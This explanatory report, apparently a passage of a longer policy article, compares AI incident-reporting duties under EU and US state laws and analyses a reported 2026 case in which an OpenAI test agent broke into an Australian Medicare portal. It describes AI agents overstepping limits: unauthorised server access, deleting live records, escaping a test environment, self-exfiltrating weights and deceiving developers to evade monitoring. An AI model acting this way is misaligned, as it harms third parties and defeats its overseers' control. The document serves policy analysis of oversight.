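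The GDPR reporting duty depends on what happened to the data. It applies to personal data breaches, which are breaches of security that lead to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The organisation that decides how and why the data is used must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The notice covers the kind of breach, the approximate number of people and records affected, the likely consequences and the organisation's response. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected.

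The organisation must also document every breach internally, including those it does not report, and the authority can inspect that record. Many small leaks by AI systems should therefore be in these internal records, though outsiders cannot count them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed requiring notices only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours, so more cases would appear only in internal records.

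### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have begun to. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
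- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Deception of the developer is the only type of incident that must be reported even if it has caused no harm. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, so a developer could comply without providing any log entries.

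New York amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53. The main difference for reporting is the deadline, which is 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

### Who can read the reports

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report, but only with anonymised and combined information. The public therefore could not check whether a particular failure was reported.

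Reports under the EU laws are nearly as private. Under Article 73, national authorities pass reports to the Commission, but the article does not require anyone to publish them. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to tell affected users, and ENISA can add a publicly known flaw to the European Union Vulnerability Database once a fix exists. Of these laws, the Cyber Resilience Act is therefore the most likely to produce an entry that a security team can look up. Under the GDPR, the people at high risk learn of the breach directly, and the public may hear of it from them.

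### The support assistant under these laws

Suppose the support assistant's owner is in the EU, the connecting software is sold there, and the model's developer is large enough that all of these laws apply to it.

| Duty | A: table sent to a stranger | B: live records deleted | C: wrong customer's address |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | No |
| AI Act, largest models | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely |
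| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably, by the software's maker | Probably not | No |
| GDPR | Yes, by the company | Depends on the backup | Depends on the other customer's situation |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No | No | No |

Variant A could lead two companies to file reports. The assistant's owner would notify the data protection authority that a stranger had received 48,210 customer rows. The maker of the connecting software would report an exploited vulnerability if the flaw was in its product and it knew about the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require the owner to tell the maker, so the second report might never be filed. The maker could also argue that its customer had chosen risky settings, as it could when refusing a CVE identifier.

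Variant B counts as a breach under the GDPR even without an attacker, because the regulation covers accidental destruction. If the company restored the customer table from a backup within the hour, it could reasonably record the breach internally and notify nobody. It would have to notify the authority if the table was the only list of customers waiting for medical supplies. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably not apply, since nobody attacked the product and the company had granted the permission to delete tables.

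Variant C closely resembles an example in the European Data Protection Board's 2021 guidelines on breaches. Two customers of a shoe retailer received each other's orders, including the packing slips with their personal details, and the regulators considered an internal record sufficient. The company could likewise record one misdirected address only internally. But if the other customer was hiding from a violent former partner, the risk would be high, and the company would have to tell both her and the authority.

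The only reason the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply here is that customer support is not a high-risk use. If the same assistant handled job applications after December 2027 and sent one applicant's details to another, its provider would have to assess whether this breached rules protecting fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, and the Act's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of victims.

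If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, a signatory to the Code of Practice should report it within five days. The GDPR would not apply unless personal data was involved. California would require a report only if the copying caused injury or catastrophic damage, or involved deceiving the developer in the way SB 53 describes.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, an incident that seems to fall outside all of these duties. OpenAI was internally testing an unreleased model that lacked the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of correspondence that the government released in November, describes how the agent tried and failed to get non-public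 data from another health agency. The agent then found that, without an account or password, it could make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file on the server. It also retrieved non-public data, which ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes as aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Accounts differ on the date because the break-in took place early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

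| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
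| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The government then took more than a week to handle it, partly because the agency had rated the incident low-impact.

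On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had since learned that it was better to notify people with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports him saying that staff contacted technical counterparts because they had seen the breach as a technical matter. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* records that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

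This is the company's own account of its motives. Checking facts may explain part of the 29 days between 12 August and the email. But the email was only five paragraphs long, so OpenAI could probably have sent a similar first notice in August.

A legal deadline could have shortened only those 29 days. The deadlines in these laws all start when a company becomes aware of an incident or determines that one has occurred, so none would have affected the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Better monitoring might have shortened that earlier period. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now watches training models in real time, and that this had enabled it to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours.

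The breach also fits none of the reporting triggers well. As far as anyone has found, it exposed no personal data, so a rule like the GDPR's would not apply. SB 53 was in force and OpenAI is a Californian company, but the breach caused no injury or catastrophic damage, and the published accounts do not describe the agent deceiving OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack, in which agents escaped their test environment, comes closer to SB 53's fourth kind of incident. If OpenAI reported that attack to California, the report is confidential.

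The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report an exploited vulnerability, but its definition of exploitation covers only vulnerabilities exploited by a "malicious actor". If the portal had been a commercial product on sale in the EU, it is unclear whether its manufacturer would have had to report the vulnerability. An agent looking for spending figures is not obviously malicious, though it was not doing good-faith security research either. The manufacturer might still have had to report a severe incident.

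### Australia's response

The inquiry's committee sent early advice to the prime minister in a letter on 12 October. It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review, but did not publish the review's findings.

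Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. Under another recommendation, the government would explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. Neither recommendation creates a duty yet, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The Australian Federal Police have not opened an investigation into the breach. They told the inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

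Misaligned behaviour would be a new kind of trigger for mandatory reports. It would cover the Medicare breach without anyone having to prove harm, malice or a leak of personal data. The scope of the duty would depend heavily on how the law defined misalignment. Information Age explains it as an AI system taking actions that its users did not intend, which would also cover variant B and many smaller mistakes that people correct within minutes. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents, so even a much narrower duty could bring a regulator many reports.
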